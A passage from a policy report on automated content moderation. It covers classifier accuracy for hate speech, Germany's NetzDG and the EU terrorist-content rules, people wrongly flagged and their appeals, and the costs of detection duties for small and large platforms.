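The best evidence on software that judges speech comes from hate speech, a broader category that overlaps with incitement. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), by Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, sampled 540,000 of the public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's own rules. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Violent hate, the category closest to incitement, made up 0.025% of tweets,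 or 250 per million. It consists of explicit calls for physical harm or extermination, and direct threats.

The researchers then tested popular open-source classifiers, Google's Perspective service, and GPT-5.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model that they gave no examples to learn from. None achieved both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1 found a large share of the hateful tweets but also flagged many harmless ones. Among the tweets that the best classifiers scored as most hateful, 38% were offensive but not hateful, such as insults that didn't target a protected group. The classifiers also flagged people who quoted hate speech without endorsing it.

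Even a search for explicit phrases can return mostly false positives. The researchers searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases that call for killing members of a particular group, such as "kill all jews". Only five of the 90 matches were genuine violent hate, so a filter that deleted every match would have been wrong 94% of the time.

Software was much better at ranking tweets by how likely they were to be hateful than at deciding which ones were. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the classifiers scored highest. If 2,900 of a million tweets were hateful, reviewers who read the 32,000 highest-scoring tweets would find about 1,450 hateful ones, or roughly one in 22. Deleting all 32,000 automatically would remove about 21 other tweets for each hateful one, but reviewers would find hateful tweets about 16 times as often as if they read tweets at random.

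Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which moderators start with the tweets that score highest for hatefulness and early engagement. With the number of moderators the platform had reported, it would have prevented only 24.5% of early engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. They assumed that three people review every tweet, which probably overstates the work involved. Even so, the results suggest that a law requiring classifiers would achieve little if companies could install them without hiring enough moderators.

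GPT-5.1 is no longer among the strongest models. Newer ones may do better, but disagreement among people about what counts as hateful limits how much. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, the annotators' agreement was 0.50. It was higher, at 0.65, on whether hateful tweets were violent. A legal duty limited to explicit violence would therefore be easier to define and test, though the content it covers would be rarer.

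### Arabic, Hebrew and other languages

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that language models fail to detect toxic content more often in some languages than in others. In the Twitter study, classifiers did particularly badly in non-European languages. In the simulation, about 1,000 moderators could prevent most engagement with hateful tweets in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many, partly because there were more Arabic tweets and partly because detection was weaker.

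Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to review how it had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. The reviewers interviewed staff and affected people, examined individual cases and analysed internal data, and published their findings in September 2022.

Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, after adjusting for the number of speakers. Its systems also flagged potential violations before anyone reported them far more often in Arabic than in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis, so more Hebrew content that broke its rules stayed up. But Meta also missed incitement against Israelis and wrongly removed some Israeli posts.

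Other problems would have remained even with a Hebrew classifier. BSR suspected that the Arabic classifiers made more mistakes with Palestinian Arabic and that Meta had sent posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. Meta's rules on designated terrorist organisations, which partly reflect legal obligations, also contributed to the heavier enforcement in Arabic. One of the worst mistakes came from a list of blocked terms rather than a classifier. A contractor updating the list from US Treasury data added #AlAqsa because the data included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Searches then hid a hashtag that people were using for one of Islam's holiest mosques.

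The review gives better evidence that treatment was unequal than of how large the difference was. It gives no error rates because nobody knew how much content in each language actually broke the rules. Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users* stresses that the reviewers found instances of unintentional bias but no intentional bias.

By June 2025 Meta had fully carried out 16 of the 21 recommendations, according to its final update (Meta, 2025). In November 2024 it launched a system that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors but has not said by how much. It decided not to track how much hate targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, citing a lack of resources. Without those figures, outsiders can't easily tell whether the software protects some groups better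 than others.

Translating posts into English to get around weak detection in smaller languages can remove their hostility. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) gives the example of a Spanish insult, roughly "What shitty people!", that became "What bad people!" in English and so looked less hateful. The language models in that study also missed sarcastic and veiled attacks in English, though one of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is now several generations old.

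### Germany's experiment with fast removal

Germany provides the best evidence on whether legal pressure reduces the harm from hateful posts. Its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required social networks to delete "obviously illegal" content within 24 hours of a report, according to Eurozine's *No freedom to hate*. From January 2018, networks with more than two million users risked fines of up to €50 million. The EU's Digital Services Act largely replaced the law in 2024. NetzDG required platforms to respond to complaints rather than search for illegal posts, so it is only indirect evidence about a duty to detect them.

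In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) used Perspective to score the toxicity of tweets about refugees. They compared users whose tweets had been the most toxic before the law with everyone else. After the law took effect, the toxicity of the first group's tweets fell by 19% relative to its earlier average. Perspective often misjudges individual tweets, but its errors matter less in an average over many tweets, provided that the errors didn't change when the law took effect. The researchers could see only tweets that were still online, so the fall reflects both deletions and people choosing milder language.

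To see whether violence also fell, researchers compared German municipalities with different numbers of Facebook followers of the AfD, a far-right party. After the law, anti-refugee incidents fell by a further 1% for each additional standard deviation in followers per head. Trends had been similar in municipalities with many and few followers before the law, which makes other explanations less likely.

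The researchers also compared Germany with a weighted combination of other countries whose hate crime figures had resembled Germany's before the law, and estimated that NetzDG prevented about 250 hate crimes a year. This estimate covers all hate crimes, including those unrelated to refugees. It is less certain than the comparison between municipalities because it depends on a single country, where another change around the same time could have affected the result.

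The law's effect on anti-refugee incidents was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, and social media users' attitudes to refugees did not improve. Jiménez Durán and colleagues conclude that the law probably made attacks harder to coordinate.

Tonneau and colleagues found less evidence that the law had an effect. Five months after their sample day in 2022, 12 of 74 hateful German tweets (16%) had disappeared, compared with 20% across all eight languages. The German sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect, and the researchers used Twitter's definition of hate rather than German law. They suggest that the law may have been weak in practice because regulators fined platforms for poor reporting and other procedural failures, not for leaving illegal posts up. These results don't contradict the earlier fall in toxicity, since a law can discourage people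 from writing hateful posts without making the platform delete a larger share of them.

### Deleting lawful comments

A law that prevents violence may still cause platforms to delete too much. Researchers at The Future of Free Speech, an American think tank, collected nearly 1.3 million comments from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden for *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024). They recorded which comments disappeared during two weeks in the summer of 2023, and legal experts reviewed deleted comments to judge whether they broke national law.

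| Country | Facebook comments deleted | Share of those that were legal | YouTube comments deleted | Share of those that were legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.58% | 99.7% | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| Sweden | 0.46% | 94.6% | 4.07% | 94.6% |
| France | 1.19% | 92.1% | 7.23% | 87.5% |

On average, more than 56% of the deleted comments were ordinary opinions without hate speech or personal attacks. The think tank suggests that German platforms may have deleted too much because they feared fines.

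The data can't establish this. The researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. The legal comments also included spam, which platforms have good reason to remove. In Sweden and France, which had no NetzDG, most deleted comments were legal too. An earlier study of five Danish media pages on Facebook found that only 1.1% of deleted comments were illegal, similar to the German figures. NetzDG may have increased the deletion of lawful comments, but it can't be the main reason that most deleted comments were legal. The figures also predate 2025, when Meta narrowed its automated searches.

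The two studies are compatible because one measured crimes and the other measured which kinds of comments disappeared. If 1,000 comments disappear from a page and three of them are illegal posts that would have helped a group organise an attack, deleting them could prevent a crime even though the other 997 were lawful. Platforms could also reduce violence by deleting hateful comments that are legal but still encourage attackers.

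Neither study measured both effects in the same place and period, so they can't show how much lawful speech Germany lost for each crime it prevented. Jiménez Durán and colleagues acknowledge that a full assessment would have to consider harm to free speech. The German government's 2020 evaluation lacked the data to judge the quality of platforms' decisions, according to the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*.

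In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) recommend that legislators adopt clear, narrow rules based on existing law. They also suggest that language models could soften hateful wording instead of deleting the post. That might preserve more of the discussion, but it would attribute to users words they did not write, which some may find worse than deletion.

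### The EU's one-hour rule

The EU's regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since June 2022, relies on public authorities to decide what is illegal. A national authority that finds terrorist content can order a hosting service of any size to remove it or block access within an hour. The company doesn't need to interpret the speaker's intent or use detection software to comply.

Under Article 5, however, an authority can decide that a service is "exposed" to terrorist content, for example because it has received two or more removal orders in 12 months. The service must then take "specific measures" to stop such content from spreading. FRA explains that the service chooses the measures, which may include automated tools under human supervision. Article 5 can therefore work as a limited detection duty for services that an authority has found to be exposed.

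The most detailed evidence on the regulation comes from the Netherlands. *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), which the consultancy Ecorys carried out for WODC, the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, drew on documents, 28 interviews and comparisons with Germany, Ireland and Sweden. The Dutch authority issued about 330 removal orders in 2024 and 2025, and companies complied with almost all of them on time. Those were around a fifth of all orders in the EU, which implies an EU total of about 1,650 over the two years.

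The authority's staff still search by hand because they have no automated detection tools. About three-quarters of the content they flag never leads to an order, either because it is extreme but doesn't clearly meet the legal definition, or because it disappears before they can act. A classifier would have to make many difficult judgments, since much of what even trained staff flag turns out to be lawful or uncertain. The legal assessment and checks with the police also take time, so a video may stay online for much longer than an hour before the authority issues an order.

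The evaluators found no sign that the authority systematically removed lawful content. But nobody had appealed against an order, so no court had tested its decisions. The evaluators also couldn't say whether the regulation had reduced the amount of terrorist content, because nobody had measured how much there was beforehand and some of it had moved to other platforms or encrypted services. The European Commission had been more confident in its 2024 report, which concluded that the regulation had helped limit the spread of such content.

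FRA interviewed 62 officials, company staff and other experts, and was more worried about errors than the Dutch evaluators were. It found that moderation by authorities and platforms can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often receives less scrutiny. The two assessments differ partly because the Dutch evaluators focused on official orders, while FRA also examined what platforms remove on their own initiative. Because there are so few orders, platforms' own decisions probably affect far more users.

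The Dutch authority has never declared a service exposed to terrorist content, partly because it lacks a clear framework for judging whether a company's measures are good enough. The evaluators called this a missed opportunity. Ireland's media regulator, by contrast, made four such findings against social media platforms in 2024 and 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*. In Germany, a provider may be fined for allegedly taking insufficient measures, according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office*.

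If more platforms are found to be exposed to terrorist content, companies could come to rely on automated tools. Tech Against Terrorism Europe warns that enforcement by software alone could affect marginalised groups and activists most. In February 2026 the European Commission said it would complete its own evaluation of the Terrorist Content Online Regulation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026).

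## What happens to people who are wrongly flagged

People who are wrongly flagged can lose a single comment, lose an account they have used for years to store photographs and reach customers, or spend months under police investigation. The outcome depends on what they are accused of and whether anyone notices the mistake in time.

### From a flag to a police investigation

A flag can pass through five stages, and someone has a chance to catch a mistake at each of them.

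| Stage | What happens | Who can catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Software matches a file or gives it a high score | A second tool |
| Review | An employee or contractor looks at the file | The reviewer |
| Penalty | The company deletes the post, or restricts or closes the account | The user, by appealing |
| Report | For child abuse, the company sends the file to a clearing house such as NCMEC | Staff at the clearing house |
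| Investigation | Police decide whether to act | Officers, prosecutors or a judge |

A mistaken penalty for most violations on Meta's platforms does limited harm, because strikes expire after a year and the first usually brings only a warning. But Meta can close an account after one violation it considers severe enough, and it gives posting child sexual exploitation content as an example. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a ruling by the body Meta set up to review its moderation, describes these rules. A single false flag for child exploitation can therefore lead Meta to close an account with no previous strikes.

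One mistake can also affect linked accounts. In *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, Ströbele Romero (2026) describes how Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, lost the Instagram accounts of a podcast and an equipment-hire project because Meta had closed the Facebook account linked to them.

The company decides on the penalty and the police decide on the investigation, so correcting one mistake does not correct the other.

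### The father whom Google reported

In February 2021 Google closed the account of a San Francisco father known publicly as Mark. He had photographed his toddler's genitals for a medical consultation and texted the pictures to his wife to send to the doctor. Google's AI detector flagged the pictures as possible child abuse, according to Techdirt's *Horrifying*. Hash matching would not have flagged pictures he had just taken.

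Google reported a father to the authorities. He learned of the investigation in December, when an envelope arrived from the San Francisco police. The police concluded that no crime had occurred, but by then he had lost his phone plan and more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs, including pictures of his son's first years, according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*.

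EFF reports that Google employees reviewed the father's flagged photograph and then his entire collection of pictures of family and friends. Google still refused to restore his account, even after he showed the company that police had cleared him and The New York Times asked about the case. Houston police cleared another father whom Google had reported in similar circumstances.

Jon Callas, a technologist at EFF, said there could be "tens, hundreds, thousands more of these", according to the New York Times report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Callas was speculating, but he had good reason to expect hidden cases because few people would publicise such an accusation.

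An innocent person can also be flagged when the tool identifies the file correctly. Mark Russo, an app developer, uploaded a widely used set of AI training data to Google Drive without knowing that it contained child abuse images. Google suspended his accounts and locked him out for months, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*. Russo reported the dataset to a child-safety organisation, which led to its removal. A law limited to known images might not have prevented his suspension, although it would have protected the father in San Francisco.

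### Meta's account bans in 2025

In 2025 tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly closed their Facebook or Instagram accounts, and many said it had accused them of child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC, according to BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police*.

A former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May after it accused him of breaching its child exploitation rules. He appealed, and in June a human moderator confirmed the ban. At the end of July Instagram restored the account, apologised and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about his case, Meta banned him again, this time on Facebook too. He feared the police would come to his door.

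A 21-year-old woman in Texas lost her account for just over two weeks under the same policy. Meta did not tell her which post had led to this. She wondered whether the software had misjudged a picture of her and a friend of the same age in bikini tops. ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* (2025) describes the owner of a children's gym in California who lost his business accounts, a personal account and an account for his dog. Meta restored them after the broadcaster stepped in.

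Meta admitted that it had wrongly banned some Facebook Groups but denied any wider problem. It often lifted bans when the BBC raised individual cases, so at least some of the complaints were justified, though people who contact the BBC are not a random sample and some may have broken the rules. Meta said in July that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images involving children. If 1% of those removals were mistakes, Meta wrongly removed 6,350 accounts.

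The Oversight Board addressed the subject in June 2026, in its first ruling on an account ban. It upheld the ban, which was for threats against a journalist. More than 750 people sent in comments, and many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation content or that they had no way to appeal. The Board cannot hear such appeals under its current rules. It asked companies to give detailed reasons for closing an account and to prioritise human review in borderline cases, but made no formal recommendations to Meta.

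Board member Michael McConnell wrote that users often find appeals "opaque, impractical or unavailable", as quoted in Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026).

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation published in July. The investigation describes Athenia Rodney, who runs a group commemorating the end of slavery in the United States. Hackers seized her accounts, and Meta banned them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta's staff, but got the accounts back only after the newspaper intervened. Meta's spokesman said that its older moderation tools, not its new AI, had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised.

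In the EU, platforms must give users clear and specific reasons for such decisions. According to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints under the Digital Services Act in 2025, most often about restrictions that platforms had not properly explained. The regulator has opened 26 proceedings.

### How often appeals succeed

Since the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) took effect, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to platforms, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates from the largest platforms' reports that, in the second half of 2025, they reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million appeals for which they disclosed an outcome. The reversal rate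 was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN.

Few of these decisions resemble the cases above. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law. Appeals over child abuse material succeed much less often. The European Commission reports that in 2024 Meta reversed its decision in about 1,800 of 76,900 such appeals from EU users (2.3%), and Google reinstated 19 accounts after 216 appeals. These low rates may mean most decisions were correct, or that appeals don't work well. That year, Google's reviewers rejected only 10 of the files that hash matching had flagged, so appeals probably corrected some mistakes that reviewers had missed or never saw.

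Users in the EU can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the courts, whose decisions do not bind the platform. Users rarely take this option. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, or about one for every 3,000 appeals that platforms decided.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest of these bodies, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and other services. It made more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It could examine the content in nearly 3,000 of those cases, and it disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. The remaining decisions, 72% of the total, went to the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content.

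The 59% mostly reflects complaints that a platform removed too little, as a breakdown by type of dispute shows.

| What the user complained about | Eligible disputes | Cases with content to review | Platform overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform left harmful content up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform removed the user's content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
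| The platform suspended the user's account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

People who lose an account have the least chance of a real review. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended accounts. The Centre also does not accept cases about child abuse material, hacked accounts or impersonation, so most of the people the BBC described could not have used it.

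A default decision often doesn't change what happens to the content. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report that User Rights, a Berlin dispute settlement body where two of them work, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases. It decided 66% of its cases about restricted content on the basis of missing information. TikTok ultimately handled the content as User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%.

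### Why overturn rates are not error rates

An overturn rate describes only the decisions that people challenged, and people whom a platform has wronged are more likely to challenge one. Let *e* be the share of all removals that are wrong, *w* the share of wrongly treated users who appeal, and *r* the share of correctly treated users who appeal. If the platform judges every appeal correctly, then

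$$\text{overturn rate} = \frac{e \times w}{e \times w + (1 - e) \times r}$$

Platforms with very different error rates can overturn a similar share of the removals that users appeal. Suppose 10% of removals are wrong, and half of the wrongly flagged users appeal, as do 10% of the correctly flagged users. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, it will overturn about 36% of the appealed removals. If half of the wrongly flagged users still appealed, but only 1% of removals were wrong and 1% of the correctly flagged users appealed, it would overturn about 34%.

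Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that more than 90% of all removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so roughly one in ten was wrong. Meta judged this itself, against its own rules. The error rate is consistent with the large social platforms reversing 30–46% of the decisions that users appeal.

Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in those three months. Users posted hundreds of billions of items in that time. If the total was 200 billion, Meta could have wrongly removed almost 200 million.

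Overturn rates can also understate mistakes, because platforms may reject valid appeals, as one did at first with Ryan's. Users may also fear being penalized for complaining. In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms suspended users 1.65 million times for clearly unfounded complaints, 1.5 million of them on YouTube.

### Who bears the errors

The best evidence that mistakes affect some groups more than others is still that Meta wrongly removed Arabic speakers' posts more often than Hebrew speakers' in 2021. For most other groups, the public evidence consists of individual cases.

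Ströbele Romero reports on queer, migrant and arts accounts that Meta closed without a clear explanation. They include PRAZZLE Arts, an artists' platform in Hamburg whose founder says festivals now question its reliability. These cases show how a ban can harm an organisation, but not whether Meta bans queer users more often than others. A researcher's comment to the Oversight Board (2026) draws on interviews with people whom platforms had removed by mistake. The interviewees called Meta's appeals "dysfunctional" and described buttons that did nothing or led to a blank page.

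Appeals Centre Europe overturned 306 removals on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, of which about 111 fell under the platforms' rules on nudity and sexual activity. One was of an artistic nude by a Czech photographer, who had blurred the nipples as Meta's rules require. But the rules on nudity also led to more disputes about removals than any other rules, and the Centre overturned 48% of those removals, slightly below its average for all removals.

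Sellers on online marketplaces often win their appeals. Amazon reversed its decision in 67.1% of the complaints it ruled on, and Google Shopping did so in 90.3%. Those figures don't distinguish small sellers from large ones, or show how many listings the platforms removed correctly.

Speakers of small languages may also be harmed by posts that software misses. digiQ, a Slovak group, sent Appeals Centre Europe posts that platforms had left up. The posts, mostly in Slovak, attacked Roma, migrants and other minorities. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 84% of the cases it could review. But digiQ had chosen the posts, so the figure doesn't show how Slovak compares with other languages.

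### Whether human review makes errors tolerable

Supporters of detection reply that a person checks the software's flags and that anyone harmed by a mistake can appeal. Some evidence supports this. Yubo's moderators discarded most of the wrong flags before anyone lost an account.

Review works less well when the file doesn't contain the facts needed to judge it. A moderator can see that a flagged photograph shows a sunset, but not that a doctor asked for a picture, that a woman in a bikini is 21, or that a hacker was using the account. The reviewer would have to ask the user, and Meta's users report that they seldom reach anyone at the company. The founder of PRAZZLE Arts spoke to a person at Meta only once, after paying for a subscription that promises human support, and that person could not help.

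Review also requires many staff on the largest platforms. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of 200 billion items in three months, and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each flag. Checking the 200 million false alarms would occupy nearly 4,000 full-time staff. If each check took five minutes, as it might for a conversation suspected of grooming, the work would occupy nearly 40,000. About 50 people could check the flagged pictures for a service that scans as many items as Microsoft does.

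Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI would take over much of its content enforcement in the next few years and that it would rely less on outside contractors. It says that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Its spokesman said they made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff overall. If that is right, a law requiring human review of every flag could increase errors.

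However, an appeal needs a reviewer who does not repeat the original mistake, and the same model is likely to misread the same picture twice. Meta said people would keep a key role in appeals against closed accounts and in reports to the police, but it did not answer when Ströbele Romero asked whether it guaranteed human oversight of appeals.

Human review of private files is also part of the harm, as the scientists who oppose scanning argue. On a service the size of Microsoft's, the same classifier would send reviewers about 9.6 million harmless files a year, including intimate pictures and photographs of children in the bath. Companies can hide the user's name and restrict access, and several told the European Commission that they take such precautions, but the reviewer still has to see the picture. More thorough checks can expose more, as happened when Google's staff went through a father's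 whole collection.

Legislators could make appeals more useful without exposing more files. They could require a platform to preserve an account's data until an appeal ends, to give an outside body the content behind a ban, and to reconsider the ban when police find no crime. The last rule would have required the platform to reconsider Mark's ban, because he already had the police finding.

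## What a detection duty costs and who can afford it

Platforms have to pay staff to check flags carefully and hear appeals. Critics argue that, because of these costs and the cost of the software, detection duties would burden small rivals and favor the largest companies.

The argument that large platforms can more easily afford a detection duty depends on fixed costs. A firm has to build or buy the software, connect it to its service, and keep it running. Much of that work costs the same for 100,000 users as for 100 million, so a large platform spends far less per user.

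Large platforms also have more examples to train a classifier on. Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) estimates that a high-risk service with 700,000 monthly British users would report about 311 cases of CSAM a year, which is too few to train a good classifier. Meta, by comparison, acted on 1.5 million items from the EU in 2024. A small service may therefore have to depend on a rival's tools. Microsoft helped to develop PhotoDNA, for example, and Google lets some organisations use its classifier for new abuse images.

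Some large companies have supported such duties. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), told the US Congress that platforms should keep their legal immunity for users' posts only if they could show they had adequate systems for finding unlawful content. Facebook already had such systems. Zuckerberg added that the standard could vary with a platform's size.

Critics often cite the cost of Content ID, the YouTube system that matches uploads with copyrighted works. By 2018 Google had spent more than $100 million on it, up from $60 million two years earlier, according to VentureBeat's *YouTube*. YouTube's *Copyright Transparency Report* put the total spent on all its copyright tools at "hundreds of millions of dollars" by 2021. But Google was building its own system for one of the world's largest video sites, and wanted to show that it took piracy seriously. A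 small service can rent a list of fingerprints instead of building its own system.

### What hash matching costs

Ofcom assumes that installing hash matching takes a software engineer between two and 18 months, plus the same amount of time from other professionals, such as lawyers and product managers, at a total cost of £17,000 to £339,000. Maintenance costs a quarter of that each year. The service also pays for software, data, and people to review and report matches. The cheapest membership of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which gives access to its list of abuse images and to matching technology, costs £1,000 a year.

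The table gives Ofcom's estimates, in 2023 prices, for three hypothetical services. The cost per user is the ten-year cost divided by the number of monthly British users.

| | File-sharing service, 70,000 users | High-risk service, 700,000 users | Medium-risk service, 7 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs per year | £8,000–£91,000 | £33,000–£150,000 | £118,000–£224,000 |
| Total cost over ten years | £73,000–£997,000 | £262,000–£1.43 million | £883,000–£1.97 million |
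| Ten-year cost per user | £1.04–£14.24 | £0.37–£2.05 | £0.13–£0.28 |
| Benefit over ten years | £527,000 | £2.83 million | £6.22 million |

Ofcom considers it very unlikely that the smallest service would face the highest costs or the largest one the lowest. But even if the smallest service had the lowest costs and the largest had the highest, the smallest would still pay nearly four times as much per user, so the critics are right about economies of scale.

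Google objected that Ofcom's cost estimates were too broad to be reliable, and Meta and others thought its labour costs were too low. Ofcom asked six respondents follow-up questions about the cost of human review, and the two that replied gave figures that broadly matched its model. Ofcom's later *Report on the use of age assurance* also supports its forecasting. It found that the direct costs of age checks on pornography sites were in line with Ofcom's estimates, although many sites lost visitors and therefore advertising revenue. Detection software is less likely to drive away visitors, since most users never notice it.

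The benefit figures are less certain. They count only the benefit of police protecting children from physical abuse, valued at £107,731 per child. For the service with 700,000 users, Ofcom expects 32 reports a year with enough evidence to act on, and assumes that police protect one child for every ten of these. That gives about three children a year, or £314,000. The one-in-ten ratio depends partly on one industry expert's estimate that 30–50% of arrests and protected children in Britain result from hash matching.

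Austria identified six children from 18,276 reports in 2024, which suggests a much lower ratio. At that rate, the same service's 311 reports would identify one child about every ten years, worth roughly £11,000 a year, less than the £33,000 minimum running cost. The comparison is rough, because Austria counted only children identified as victims, while the British figures cover every child whom police "protected or safeguarded". Ofcom also leaves out benefits it could not price, such as sparing victims the continued circulation of their pictures. The case for the measure therefore depends heavily on the value one gives those benefits.

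A service may not be able to afford the duty even if the benefits exceed the costs, because the benefits go to children and the public while the service pays the costs. Ofcom acknowledges that the costs could take a larger share of a small provider's income. The Scottish Government had raised the same concern about community and voluntary organisations.

### What it costs to look for new images

A classifier creates far more review work than hash matching does. If a platform receives a million public images a day and its classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them, staff have to check 1,000 harmless images a day. At 30 seconds each, and at the £20–£39 an hour that Ofcom assumes for moderators, this costs about £60,000 to £120,000 a year. Hash matching on the same service would produce almost no accidental matches, if the published estimate for PhotoDNA is right.

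The platform also has to test the classifier and retrain it as image generators change. A large company can spread the cost of that work over billions of uploads. A small company has to buy a product and either trust the seller's figures or hire specialists to test it.

### What happened after the EU's data-protection law

There is little causal evidence on how detection duties affect competition. The nearest comparison is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and also imposed compliance costs on both large and small firms.

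The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category regulators examined most closely.

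Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, caused about a third of the apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The loss of new apps matters even if most apps fail, because nobody can tell in advance which will succeed.

These findings apply only partly to detection duties. The GDPR applies to almost any firm that handles personal data, including a start-up with a hundred users. Britain's hash-matching measures mostly apply to services that are already large or at high risk, so they should deter fewer newcomers. The GDPR also gave websites a reason to drop outside suppliers, because it made sharing data with them riskier, whereas a detection duty gives platforms a reason to hire them.

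The finding about concentration is still a useful warning. When website owners had to judge which suppliers were legally safe, they tended to keep the best-known ones, and a platform that must satisfy a regulator has a similar reason to choose a tool the regulator already knows.

### Small services that closed or left Britain

In December 2024 Dee Kitchen, who founded the cycling forum London Fixed Gear and Single Speed, announced that the forum and about 300 other small communities on the same system would close in March 2025 because of the Online Safety Act. Kitchen cited the risk of personal liability and the cost of legal work. Members then took over the cycling forum and kept it open.

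The forum had to assess its risks and keep records, but its difficulties did not come from detection software. The hash-matching measure covered file-sharing services at high risk of abuse images, other high-risk services with more than 700,000 monthly British users, and medium- or high-risk services with more than 7 million. A cycling forum would normally fall outside all three groups.

The cost to small sites is disputed. A social-media post, *Sometimes, Ofcom bewilders me*, quotes Ofcom's view that it is probably "negligible or in the small thousands at most". The post objects that volunteers generally don't have thousands to spend on legal advice, and that such a sum is far from negligible. This is a reason to reduce the general paperwork for small sites, whether or not large platforms have to scan.

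Many services had not finished that paperwork by 2026. Ofcom's *Online Safety Business Survey* (2026) covered 125 services of different sizes. According to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's record of the Act's progress, 59% said they had mostly or fully implemented the requirements, and 67% had completed a risk assessment for illegal content. Ofcom cautions that the sample isn't representative.

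File-sharing sites provide better evidence on the effect of detection duties, because Ofcom has pressed them directly to install hash matching. At least four have done so: 1Fichier, Gofile, Pixeldrain and Transfer.it. Transfer.it's owner, Mega, made the change within five months of Ofcom raising concerns, according to Reed Smith. At least five other sites became unavailable in Britain, and Digital Watch's *Ofcom updates enforcement programme on CSAM risks in file-sharing services* reported that Yolobit was one of them.

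Sites at risk of hosting intimate images shared without consent have also responded in different ways. By late October 2026 Ofcom had contacted 25 services it considered high-risk. Several were adopting StopNCII, the database of image fingerprints that victims submit, and several others had blocked British users. Ofcom opened investigations into two more, an image-hosting service and a content-sharing service, which it did not name.

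Cost could explain some of these departures. Ofcom's lowest estimate of running costs for a file-sharing service with 70,000 users is about 11p per British user a year. A foreign site that earns less than that from each British user saves money by leaving. But some operators may have left because they did not want a regulator examining what they hosted, and nobody outside these companies can tell how many.

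### Size thresholds

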